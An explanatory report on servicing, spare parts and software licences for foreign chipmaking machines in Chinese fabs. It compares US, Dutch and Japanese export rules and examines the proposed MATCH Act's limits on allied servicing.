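# Servicing, spare parts and software updates for foreign chipmaking machines in China as a source of leverage

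## Chipmaking machines and the support they need after installation

Chipmaking machines need repairs, spare parts, calibration and software for as long as they run, and the companies that build them provide much of this support. Chinese chip factories rely heavily on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The governments of those countries have restricted sales of the most advanced models, largely to slow China's production of processors for artificial intelligence. Foreign suppliers still service many of the machines that Chinese factories already own. In 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, the MATCH Act, that would press allied countries to stop this servicing.

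Servicing means everything a toolmaker does for a machine after installation. How much leverage it provides depends on what the machines do and how hard they are to maintain.

### What happens in a fab

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, which in modern plants are discs 300 millimetres across. The chips are built up in layers, and each layer takes the wafer through a similar sequence of machines. A deposition machine lays down a thin film. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a circuit pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. An etching machine cuts the pattern into the film below, and measurement tools check dimensions, alignment and defects. Shen Bo, the China president of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and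 that a deviation in any of them can cost the fab a great deal.

Applied Materials, an American company, is strongest in deposition, and Lam Research, also American, is strongest in etching. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells both kinds of machine, along with the equipment that coats wafers for lithography. KLA, another American company, leads in measurement and inspection. These four companies and ASML are the five large foreign suppliers to China. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that state-owned enterprises provided most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

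Lithography has the fewest suppliers. Only ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon make these machines commercially at the level foreign fabs require. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* identifies lithography as the only step in which China has no company that could challenge the global leaders. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts ASML's share of immersion scanner shipments at 90%. Most of the argument about servicing is therefore about ASML.

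### Seven-nanometre chips without EUV

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ reflects how close to its limits the fab runs its process, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

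The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion scanners hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique ASML developed with the German lens maker Zeiss, according to ASML's *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*. The water raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35, compared with a maximum of 1 in air. A scanner's resolution is k₁ times the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture. With k₁ at 0.27, this gives 38.6 nanometres, close to the 38-nanometre limit for DUV given in The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is their only commercial maker, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to export one to China.

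"Seven-nanometre" names a generation of chips, not the size of any part of them. The tightest wiring in such a chip repeats roughly every 40 nanometres (a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres), which is far too fine to print in one immersion exposure. Fabs therefore use multi-patterning, which in its simplest form means printing and etching every second line, then coating the wafer again and printing the lines in between.

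On a multi-patterned layer, the second set of features has to land accurately between the first. Engineers call this accuracy overlay, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts it at 1.5 nanometres for ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion scanner from 2022. Some machines that have drifted by a few nanometres can still print acceptable older-generation chips, but the same drift on a multi-patterned layer can ruin the wafer. Fabs that make advanced chips therefore have the most to lose from poor calibration.

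Multi-patterning is also slow and expensive. A 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. It also estimates that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, does with EUV. The extra passes create work for other machines too, since the method requires more sophisticated etching and measurement equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, considers 7 nanometres feasible with immersion scanners but says cost and yield (the share of chips that work) become hard to sustain below that. Chinese fabs were nonetheless approaching the 5-nanometre class by October 2026, with larger chips,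 lower yields and longer production times, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML and stockpiled before restrictions took effect. SMIC's main customer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI processors and also backs fabs that operate under other names. As of August 2026, ASML machines already in China produced all of the country's advanced chips, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware.

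### What servicing consists of

An immersion scanner of the type China bought in quantity can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour, so a fab loses about 300 exposures for every hour of unplanned downtime. Because each wafer returns to the scanners dozens of times, a stopped machine soon holds up the rest of the line. Fabs track availability, the share of time a machine is fit to run production, and pay toolmakers to keep it high.

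Field service engineers based at or near the customer's fab do much of that work. Shen told TMTPost that ASML's staff in China often take calls from customers at two or three in the morning. At the end of 2023 the company expected to have more than 1,600 employees there, up from about 500 in early 2018, though some of them work in research and development. It also had 12 warehousing and logistics centres, a training centre and a repair centre there.

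Engineers stop each machine at intervals for planned maintenance, in which they clean it, replace worn components and test it. The interval usually quoted for ASML's immersion scanners is about six months. CNAS takes that figure from a single semiconductor manufacturing expert, and it is weak evidence of what happens when a fab misses a visit.

Some spare parts are ordinary industrial goods, but others have almost no alternative source. The laser that supplies the light can come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. The lenses contain ultra-pure calcium fluoride polished to a roughness of less than a nanometre, and ASML says only a few companies in the world can make optics this precise, as Tom's Hardware reported. Parts wear at very different rates, so a stock of spares may be enough to fix one fault for years but be no help with another.

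After fitting a part, engineers have to calibrate the scanner. They expose test wafers, measure the results and correct focus, stage position and overlay until the scanner is back within its specification. They also do this at intervals when nothing has broken, because lenses warm up and mechanical parts settle.

The scanner's software controls all of this. Updates fix faults, and licence keys, which are codes from the manufacturer, turn on particular functions or renew the right to use a program. A machine can therefore have functions that its owner cannot use. US officials have tried to use this control. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a December 2024 rule restricted licences for software that could configure DUV machines in ways useful for multi-patterning.

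Remote diagnosis uses data that a scanner records about itself. The manufacturer's specialists can compare a fault in one fab with similar faults elsewhere, which a fab with a few dozen machines cannot easily do. According to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), even the fabs that run the machines cannot see some of the data. This claim rests on the word of a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field and opposes an end to servicing, but it fits the way manufacturers guard their diagnostic tools.

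Maintenance keeps a machine in working order or restores it after a fault. An upgrade makes the machine better than when it was sold, for example by raising the number of wafers it processes per hour or tightening overlay. The distinction matters in law because the rules have let ASML provide basic maintenance in China while restricting upgrades that would materially improve performance, as Tom's Hardware explains.

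In a fab, the line between repairing a machine and improving it is less clear. If the manufacturer no longer makes the original version of a part, the current version may be more precise. A single software release can both fix a fault and improve alignment. Shen said ASML's service goes beyond repair to help customers optimise their processes and get full use from their equipment. Such advice can raise a fab's output without any change to the hardware.

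### How many machines there are

Three numbers circulate for the machines in China, and they measure different things.

The largest figure comes from Shen's interview with TMTPost, in which he said that ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology (measurement) machines in China by the end of 2023. The lithography machines include "dry" scanners, which work without water and mostly make older kinds of chip. Shen was describing deliveries since 1988, so the figure may include machines that their owners have since retired. It also leaves out machines delivered after 2023. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, and according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a majority of both its immersion and its dry scanners went to China, so that year must have added at least about 190 machines.

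In the same interview, Shen said ASML hoped to be able to build 600 DUV machines a year for customers worldwide. The headline of Shilov's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* mistakenly presents that figure as the number of machines for China.

China has 343 immersion scanners for making advanced chips, according to another party's tally relayed by Shilov (2026) in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 of them are ASML machines classed in the tally as capable of 7-nanometre production. The remaining 73 or so would be Nikon machines, or ASML models not classed as capable of it. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, also uses 343 but cites Shilov's article for it, so the figure is not independent confirmation. The estimate of 350 from @lithos_graphein may be the same number rounded up, and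 it assumes the whole fleet is ASML's to service.

Shipment data offer a partial check. ASML delivered 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute calculates from China's 70% share of sales that close to 90 went there. At that pace, acquiring a fleet of 270 would take three years. Chinese firms have been buying for longer than that, though seldom so fast, so a total in the low hundreds is believable. If the fleet is that size, up to a third of the ASML machines date from 2024. The fleet is young, which affects any estimate of how long it could last without help.

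ASML planned to ship about 130 immersion scanners worldwide in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, so the 343 machines equal more than two and a half years of its output at that rate. Not all of them make AI processors, because memory makers such as CXMT and YMTC also need immersion scanners. The number of AI chips each machine supports is a separate calculation.

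### What servicing earns, and what influence it leaves

ASML reports servicing and upgrades together as "installed base management". According to Tom's Hardware, this business brought in €2.8 billion of the company's €9.3 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or 30%. The published figures do not include China's share of it. If that share matched China's share of ASML's total sales that quarter, about 14%, it would come to some €390 million. The true figure is probably higher, because servicing income depends on the machines a country already has, and China bought heavily in earlier years.

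The second calculation uses figures for 2024. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's total sales to China that year at nearly $12 billion, while Nikkei Asia puts its machine sales alone at $10.45 billion. The difference of about $1.5 billion should be mostly servicing and upgrades, though the exact amount depends on the exchange rates used. By either calculation, this business is worth more than €1 billion a year to ASML, which gives the company a strong commercial reason to continue it.

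New machines are becoming a smaller part of China's relationship with its foreign suppliers. China took 41% of ASML's machine sales by value in 2024. Its share of the company's sales was 33% in 2025, and The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, puts it at roughly 16% in the first half of 2026. Once a government has blocked a sale, it can no longer use that sale as a threat, but it can still threaten to withdraw the engineers, parts and software that keep earlier purchases running. This is residual leverage, the influence that a supplier country keeps through servicing after it stops selling new machines.

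Such leverage is strong only if a fab would lose a good deal of output before it found other engineers, parts or machines. It is also hard to use twice, because a supplier that leaves loses its service income and can no longer see what the machines are doing, while the customer gains a strong reason to learn to manage alone. CNAS expects that a cut-off would significantly degrade China's immersion fleet in just a year, and says that continued servicing could extend a machine's life to 30 years. @lithos_graphein thinks withdrawal would help Chinese toolmakers, who could then service the fleet themselves, take scanners apart and collect the data that ASML now keeps to itself. Both assume that the manufacturer's support is very hard to replace today, but they disagree about what Chinese engineers would do without it. They therefore also disagree about the main question for the policy, which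 is how much influence servicing leaves once new sales stop, and for how long.

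## What US, Dutch and Japanese rules allow today

The United States bars its companies from servicing machines in fabs where Chinese firms make advanced chips. The Netherlands requires a licence for parts, software and technology for ASML's better immersion scanners, but it has let ASML keep servicing them. Japan restricts sales of new machines but still allows its companies to service those already in China. Dutch and Japanese engineers can therefore keep working in a Chinese fab that American engineers have had to leave.

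### The American ban on servicing advanced-node fabs

Export controls usually apply to goods. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export rules, cover an American-made part wherever in the world it goes, but they may not cover a foreign-made part for a foreign-made machine. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, addressed this gap by regulating the people and companies that do the work. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required "US persons" to obtain a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents.

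ArentFox Schiff's *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022), a law firm's summary, gives the original thresholds. They covered fabs making any of these:

- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or finer, or with transistors that stand up from the surface of the wafer
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM, used as working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less

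The Bureau of Industry and Security later replaced its half-pitch threshold for DRAM, because manufacturers could pack in more memory without reducing the half-pitch. Under its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a DRAM chip counts as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The new criteria also cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor.

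The current text is *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. As of August 2026, it required a licence to install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish machines at any fab where a Chinese company makes advanced chips. The bureau presumes it will refuse applications, but decides case by case when an item outside the licence requirement performs the same function. This exception may help an American firm whose foreign rival could do the same job.

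The rule now excludes individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or an allied country, unless Chinese owners hold a majority of that company. An American engineer employed by ASML or Tokyo Electron can therefore work in an advanced-node fab without breaching this provision. The exclusion covers only individuals, so Applied Materials still needs a licence as a company, whatever its engineers' nationality.

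### SMIC and the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items covered by the EAR need a licence. SMIC and several subsidiaries have been on the list since 18 December 2020, and suppliers need a licence to send them any item covered by the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

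Unlike the ban on servicing advanced-node fabs, this requirement applies however old the production line is. A valve made in California needs a licence even if SMIC wants it for a machine that makes simple power chips. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, and many of them are still running. Applied Materials could ship most of them without a licence at the time, but American parts for these machines now require one.

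The list restricts only items that fall under the EAR, so a supplier with factories abroad can still ship some parts. Applied Materials' ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, included an outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit made in Asia. Neither fell under the EAR at the time, so the company could send both to SMIC from Singapore without a licence. The implanting equipment itself came from Gloucester, Massachusetts, and needed a licence.

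Applied Materials tried to continue those sales through South Korea. In spring 2020 its trade staff began planning a process the company called "dual-build". Workers in Gloucester would build part of each implanter and send it, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea, where staff would complete and test it before sending it to SMIC. The company sped up the plan in September 2020, when the bureau told it that many shipments to SMIC now needed licences. It also applied for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts, but worried that it would lose business to foreign competitors if the bureau delayed or refused them.

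In February 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a settlement with Applied Materials, which it had charged with 54 unlicensed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and two attempted ones (*Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026). The bureau held that assembly in South Korea did not remove American equipment from US control. The $252 million penalty was the second-highest the bureau had imposed and the most the law allowed, at twice the roughly $126 million value of the goods. Applied Materials also agreed to several audits of its export compliance, and the compliance staff and senior managers responsible for the shipments no longer work there.

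The case concerned new machines, so it is limited evidence of how the bureau polices repairs. Sending American spare parts to SMIC through a foreign workshop is an obvious workaround, but it looks risky after this case because it raises much the same legal problem.

### Subsidiaries that are not on the list

A listed company's subsidiaries are not automatically listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that Applied Materials continued to supply SMIC affiliates that the bureau had not listed. It mentioned those shipments as background and did not charge the company over them.

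In September 2025 the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule to close this gap. The rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any company in which listed entities together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The bureau suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) then prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026 the rule therefore remains suspended.

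If the rule returns, American suppliers will need licences for parts going to many more fabs, including older ones. It will still miss fabs in which listed companies own less than half the shares, or in which they have hidden their ownership. Both limits matter for the Huawei-backed fabs that operate under other names. The separate ban on servicing advanced-node fabs still applies during the suspension, because it does not depend on whether a listed company owns the fab.

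### What Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may still service

Whether an American toolmaker may service a machine in China depends more on the fab than on the machine. It may service even the most tightly controlled types of equipment in a Chinese fab that makes only older chips, unless the Entity List or another restriction on the customer or the parts applies. The same job in an advanced-node fab needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security will probably refuse. The US-persons provision on advanced chips applies to fabs of companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so it does not cover fabs in China that belong to companies from elsewhere.

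US rules partly restrict servicing at SMIC's older fabs. The US-persons rule does not forbid an American engineer to recalibrate a machine there. But because SMIC is on the Entity List, the engineer needs a licence to supply any American part, program or technical document, and few repairs can be done without at least one of these.

Under US regulations in the eCFR, a supplier that does not know whether a Chinese fab produces advanced chips also needs a licence for work involving chipmaking equipment and related software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats each building as a separate fab, so a toolmaker can in principle service an older line in a building next to an advanced one. If the buildings are connected so that wafers can move between them during production, the bureau treats them as one fab unless the supplier can show that the older building does no advanced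 work.

The 2024 rule added other warning signs for service departments. One is a request to maintain a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work since it was exported. Another is a new customer whose senior engineers came from a listed company, or who wants a service originally designed for such a company. A supplier must resolve these concerns before providing the service. It must also check whether the machine reached its owner legally, because servicing an illegally exported machine can itself break the rules.

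Listed fabs that make only older chips get one narrow concession, a licence exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility. Suppliers can send them certain equipment after giving the bureau 45 days' notice, and must then report on how the fab uses it. Suppliers cannot use the exception to support maintenance of several categories of advanced equipment that the fab already owns. When the bureau created the exception, only one organisation qualified.

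These rules have changed little recently. The bureau issued a large set of chip controls in November 2026, but the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern data centres, exports of AI chips and checks by contract chipmakers, not the servicing of chipmaking machines.

### Why American rules mostly exempt Dutch and Japanese machines

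The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The December 2024 rule created two versions for chipmaking equipment. One covers specified advanced machines going to China, whoever the customer is. The other covers a wider range of equipment, including some specially designed parts, going to companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. The US Bureau of Industry and Security gives this mark to organisations it links to advanced chip production.

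Under either version, a foreign-made machine can come under US control if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, if it comes from a factory that relies on equipment derived from such technology, or if it contains a component, such as a chip, from such a factory. The last test covers almost every machine, because modern chipmaking machines are full of chips and the bureau presumes that any chip was made with at least one American tool. A toolmaker whose machine contains even one chip therefore has to assume that the test may apply and investigate whether it does.

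The Netherlands and Japan are exempt from most of this because they are among the 33 countries named in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), which does not include South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The bureau reasoned that the exempt governments belong to international export-control arrangements and have the power to control the important machines themselves. The exemption therefore rests on the assumption that they will. The MATCH Act would put pressure on these governments by threatening to apply the FDPR if they do not match American controls.

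The exemption has gaps that could affect servicing. Companies from exempt countries still need a US licence to supply Footnote 5 companies with items in category 3B993 if they ship from outside a group of close US partner countries. They also need one to transfer such items between users inside China. The definition of a transfer matters because ASML keeps warehouses in China. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the fab it was always meant for does not count as a transfer, but supplying a fab from general stock probably would.

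A second gap concerns parts made in the United States. The exemption applies to foreign-made equipment that the FDPR or American components would otherwise bring under US control, but not to American parts shipped separately. If ASML sends SMIC a laser component made in California, it needs a US licence even though the scanner was built in the Netherlands. Washington therefore already has some control over the upkeep of SMIC's Dutch machines, but only where the necessary part is American.

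### Software licence keys

The December 2024 rule clarified that a licence key, even one that only renews an existing licence, has the same export status as the software it unlocks. A key that unlocks hardware falls in the corresponding software category.

Suppose a fab buys an American program for analysing defects and renews the software licence every year. If the bureau then puts the fab on the Entity List, the supplier needs permission to send the next key, even though the fab's earlier use was lawful. If the supplier already has an export licence for the program, that licence normally covers the keys until it expires, but it does not cover upgrades.

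The bureau said its existing policies, which vary by type of product, would continue to apply to keys that switch on dormant functions. A supplier therefore cannot tell from the new provision alone whether it may unlock such a function.

The clarification has limited reach for ASML. The two new FDPR provisions apply to physical goods, so they do not by themselves bring ASML's Dutch-written software under US control. US controls do apply to keys for American software and for any foreign software that another US rule covers. Dutch law governs keys for ASML's other software.

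### The Dutch licensing system

The Dutch government introduced its own controls with the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a regulation published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette. It took effect on 1 September 2023 and requires a licence to export certain advanced equipment to any country outside the European Union, including China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023).

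A year later, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the requirement to more scanners. The regulation identifies scanners by resolution and overlay. For resolution, it uses the formula from the previous section with k₁ fixed at 0.25, and it covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. An immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 meets this threshold because it reaches 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A dry scanner using the same light falls outside it because its numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, which limits its resolution to about 48 nanometres.

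The rules then divide immersion scanners by overlay. The original controls covered those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, and the 2024 extension added those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. The added machines included ASML's 1970di and 1980di models, according to a Reuters story in AJOT (2024), a transport journal.

The list also covers specially designed parts and accessories for these machines, and the software and technology needed for their use. European export law defines "use" to include installation, maintenance, repair and overhaul. Spare parts, software updates and repair procedures sent from the Netherlands can therefore require a licence, even for a scanner exported years before the government restricted it. The Dutch foreign ministry confirmed this for parts and updates in September 2024.

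ASML can still service Chinese fabs because a licence requirement is not a ban. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the ministry made this point about the original controls and said the cabinet would decide on each application separately. Licences already granted remain valid for their stated term when the government extends the list.

A single Dutch licence probably covers many deliveries. The government expected the 2024 extension to produce nine applications at first and five a year after that, from all the affected companies. China has hundreds of immersion scanners that constantly need parts, so ASML alone would have to file far more applications if it needed a separate licence for every lens, sensor and software update. The licence requirement does not cover dry scanners or immersion scanners with an overlay worse than 2.40 nanometres.

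The Dutch rules control what leaves the Netherlands, so they affect a technician hired in Shanghai mainly through the parts, software and instructions the technician needs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis, reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire directly for work in China, though ASML may send specialists from elsewhere for some jobs. It also quotes an ASML job advertisement that requires applicants to have legal access to technology controlled under the EAR. American law can therefore affect which engineers ASML employs, even when a repair needs no US licence.

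### The licences that were supposed to lapse

In late August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would stop ASML from maintaining its most advanced DUV scanners in Chinese fabs by letting the company's licences for maintenance and spare parts expire at the end of the year. Van Gerven (2024) relayed the story in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, an article for the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips. Washington had reportedly threatened to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) against ASML and Tokyo Electron if their governments did not end the servicing themselves. All of these claims came from anonymous sources.

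The extended scanner list followed on 6 September, and some people mistook it for the promised servicing ban. Four days later the foreign ministry told Reuters that parts and software updates for the newly listed machines would need a licence too. AJOT reported that the ministry also indicated it was not planning further restrictions on servicing.

ASML still has engineers in China. ChinaTalk found in 2026 that the Netherlands and Japan still allowed their companies to service equipment in Chinese fabs, including fabs known to make advanced chips. The companies could even service machines that they could no longer sell there. If Bloomberg's sources were right that the Dutch government planned to end servicing altogether, it did not carry out the plan. It may have renewed ASML's licences in full, or issued narrower ones that allow basic maintenance. The licence terms are not public, and the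 engineers' presence fits either explanation.

The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) extended the Dutch list again from 1 April 2025, and again left existing licences under the earlier terms. In November 2025 the scanners with the best overlay moved from the Dutch list to the common European one. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) records this change and keeps scanners with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres on the Dutch list. Dutch customs converted the affected licences for the rest of their term, so the move did not end any servicing they allowed.

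### The limit on upgrades

ASML is reportedly allowed to keep listed scanners in China working, but not to improve their overlay or raise their throughput by more than 1%. For a machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour, 1% is fewer than three wafers an hour.

The throughput limit is probably based on entry 3B801.f.7 of the November 2025 list. This entry covers equipment designed or modified to increase the number of wafers a listed immersion scanner processes per hour by at least 1%, over any period of time. An upgrade kit that does this is therefore controlled separately from the scanner. A replacement part that restores a worn machine to its original speed does not fit the description, but it may still need a licence as a specially designed part.

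This entry requires a licence for larger improvements but does not forbid them, so the reported prohibition must come from the government's decisions on applications or from conditions in ASML's licences. The limit on overlay must come from the same sources, since the list has no equivalent entry for it. That limit is clearly meant to stop ASML from turning a scanner already in China into one it would have needed a licence to ship there. Improving a scanner's overlay from 2.0 to 1.4 nanometres, for example, would move it into the more tightly controlled class.

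The Dutch list also covers software for computational lithography, which uses models of the printing process to correct the patterns on a mask. Such software can improve a fab's results without any change to the scanner, so a rule limited to hardware upgrades would not cover it.

The limit is also hard to enforce because repair and improvement overlap in practice. An inspector would need a scanner's original specification and service history to tell whether ASML had restored or improved it.

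### What Japan allows

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. It has since added items such as electron microscopes for examining chips. As in the Netherlands, the rules list products without naming China, but exports to China need individual approval, while exports to many friendly countries do not.

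Japanese law controls goods and technology separately. Whether Tokyo Electron needs a licence for a spare part depends on whether the part meets a description on the goods list. For repair data and software, it depends on the technology list. A general permission for "servicing" would not settle whether the parts, data or software need licences, and a shortage of licensed parts could in principle delay a repair that Japan otherwise allows.

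ChinaTalk reports that Tokyo Electron can still service advanced deposition and etching machines in China, including in fabs that make advanced-node chips. Applied Materials and Lam Research, which make competing machines, cannot do this without a US licence. The article is good evidence that Japanese servicing continues, but it does not describe any licences that Tokyo Electron holds or limits on what it may improve.

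Japan's exemption from most of the FDPR protects this work as the Dutch one does, and has the same gaps. For example, Tokyo Electron needs US permission to send an American-made component to SMIC, even for use in a Japanese machine.

### The three regimes compared

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parts** | Suppliers need a licence for advanced-node fabs, and for American parts going to SMIC's listed companies at any fab. They can supply many older, unlisted fabs. | ASML needs a licence for specially designed parts for listed immersion scanners. Parts for dry scanners fall outside this requirement. | A part needs a licence if it meets a description on the goods list. Supply to Chinese fabs continues. |
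| **Engineers** | American companies need a licence to service a Chinese company's advanced-node fab, and the bureau presumes refusal. Individual Americans may work there for allied firms. | ASML's engineers still work in Chinese fabs. The rules affect them mainly through the parts, software and technology they receive. | Tokyo Electron's engineers may still work in Chinese fabs, including advanced-node ones. |
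| **Software** | A licence key has the same status as the software it unlocks, even when it only renews existing use. | Software and updates for listed scanners need a licence. | Software needs a licence if it meets a description on the technology list. |
| **Upgrades** | An American company needs a licence to upgrade machines in an advanced-node fab. Rules for keys that unlock dormant functions vary by product. | ASML reportedly may not improve overlay or raise throughput by more than 1%. The list requires a licence for equipment that adds 1% or more. | Listed equipment and technology need a licence. Any specific limit on improving installed machines is unclear. |

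## The MATCH Act and the dispute over servicing by allied firms

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would stop Dutch and Japanese engineers from working in Chinese fabs that American companies have had to leave. It would give allied governments a few months to match American controls, and if they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to impose controls on their companies. Congress had not passed the bill as of 5 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

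### The machines and fabs it covers

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 13 April 2026, would restrict some machines throughout China and nearly all supplies to particular fabs.

The countrywide rule applies to equipment for which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have no adequate substitute. The sponsors consider a substitute adequate only if producers in those countries meet 75% of the four countries' combined demand and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as happy to use it as the market leader's machine. The rule automatically covers some equipment, including every immersion scanner, even the models with looser overlay that the Dutch government does not control. The Senate bill also names cryogenic etching machines, which cut features at very low temperatures, and the tools that make vertical connections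 through stacked chips.

The rule for fabs blocks a wider range of items. It covers any "applicable item", meaning anything Washington controls or could control under its export rules. A foreign product qualifies if it has any American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every powered module in a scanner would meet that test.

Under the Senate bill, these restrictions apply to any fab where a Chinese company makes advanced chips, and to every fab of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong (another Chinese contract chipmaker) and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including their older lines. They also cover Chinese toolmakers, as well as subsidiaries, affiliates and joint research partners of any of these firms. This would reach many of the Huawei-backed fabs that the suspended Affiliates Rule would miss, although officials would still have to prove the connection.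 Plants in China that foreign companies already own are exempt from the countrywide rule.

### The servicing clause and the deadline for allies

The bill defines servicing to include both remote and on-site work. It lists repair, calibration, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training, process adjustments and sharing good maintenance practices. The definition treats maintaining a machine and upgrading it alike, although ASML reportedly has to distinguish between them today.

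Under the Senate bill, the Commerce and State Departments would start talks with allied governments as soon as the bill became law. They would have 60 days to list the machines and fabs covered. By day 150 they would have to certify, for each supplier country, that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a country was taking concrete steps towards matching the controls.

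If a country had not matched the US controls, Commerce would then have to bring equipment from that country's companies under US jurisdiction. The sponsors' summary, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, describes this as applying the FDPR, which currently exempts most Dutch and Japanese machines. The bill also lets Commerce restrict what a foreign toolmaker may do with machines that contain essential American components. Once the ally adopted adequate controls of its own, Commerce could lift the American ones.

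The delay could weaken the policy by giving Chinese fabs time to stockpile spare parts. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, allied servicing could continue until the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. The sponsors foresaw stockpiling, so any extension requires the agencies to report what they have done to prevent it.

### How the House version changed

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington state Republican, introduced the House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April with co-sponsors from both parties. Less than three weeks later he offered a rewritten text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it further and approved it on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50's *HR8170* (2026).

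| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Servicing in covered fabs** | Needs a licence, which agencies must refuse | Needs a licence, with no instruction to refuse |
| **Companies covered by name or reference** | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, with their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US controls already applied on 1 January 2026 |
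| **Cryogenic etching** | Named | Not named |
| **Deadline for allies** | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
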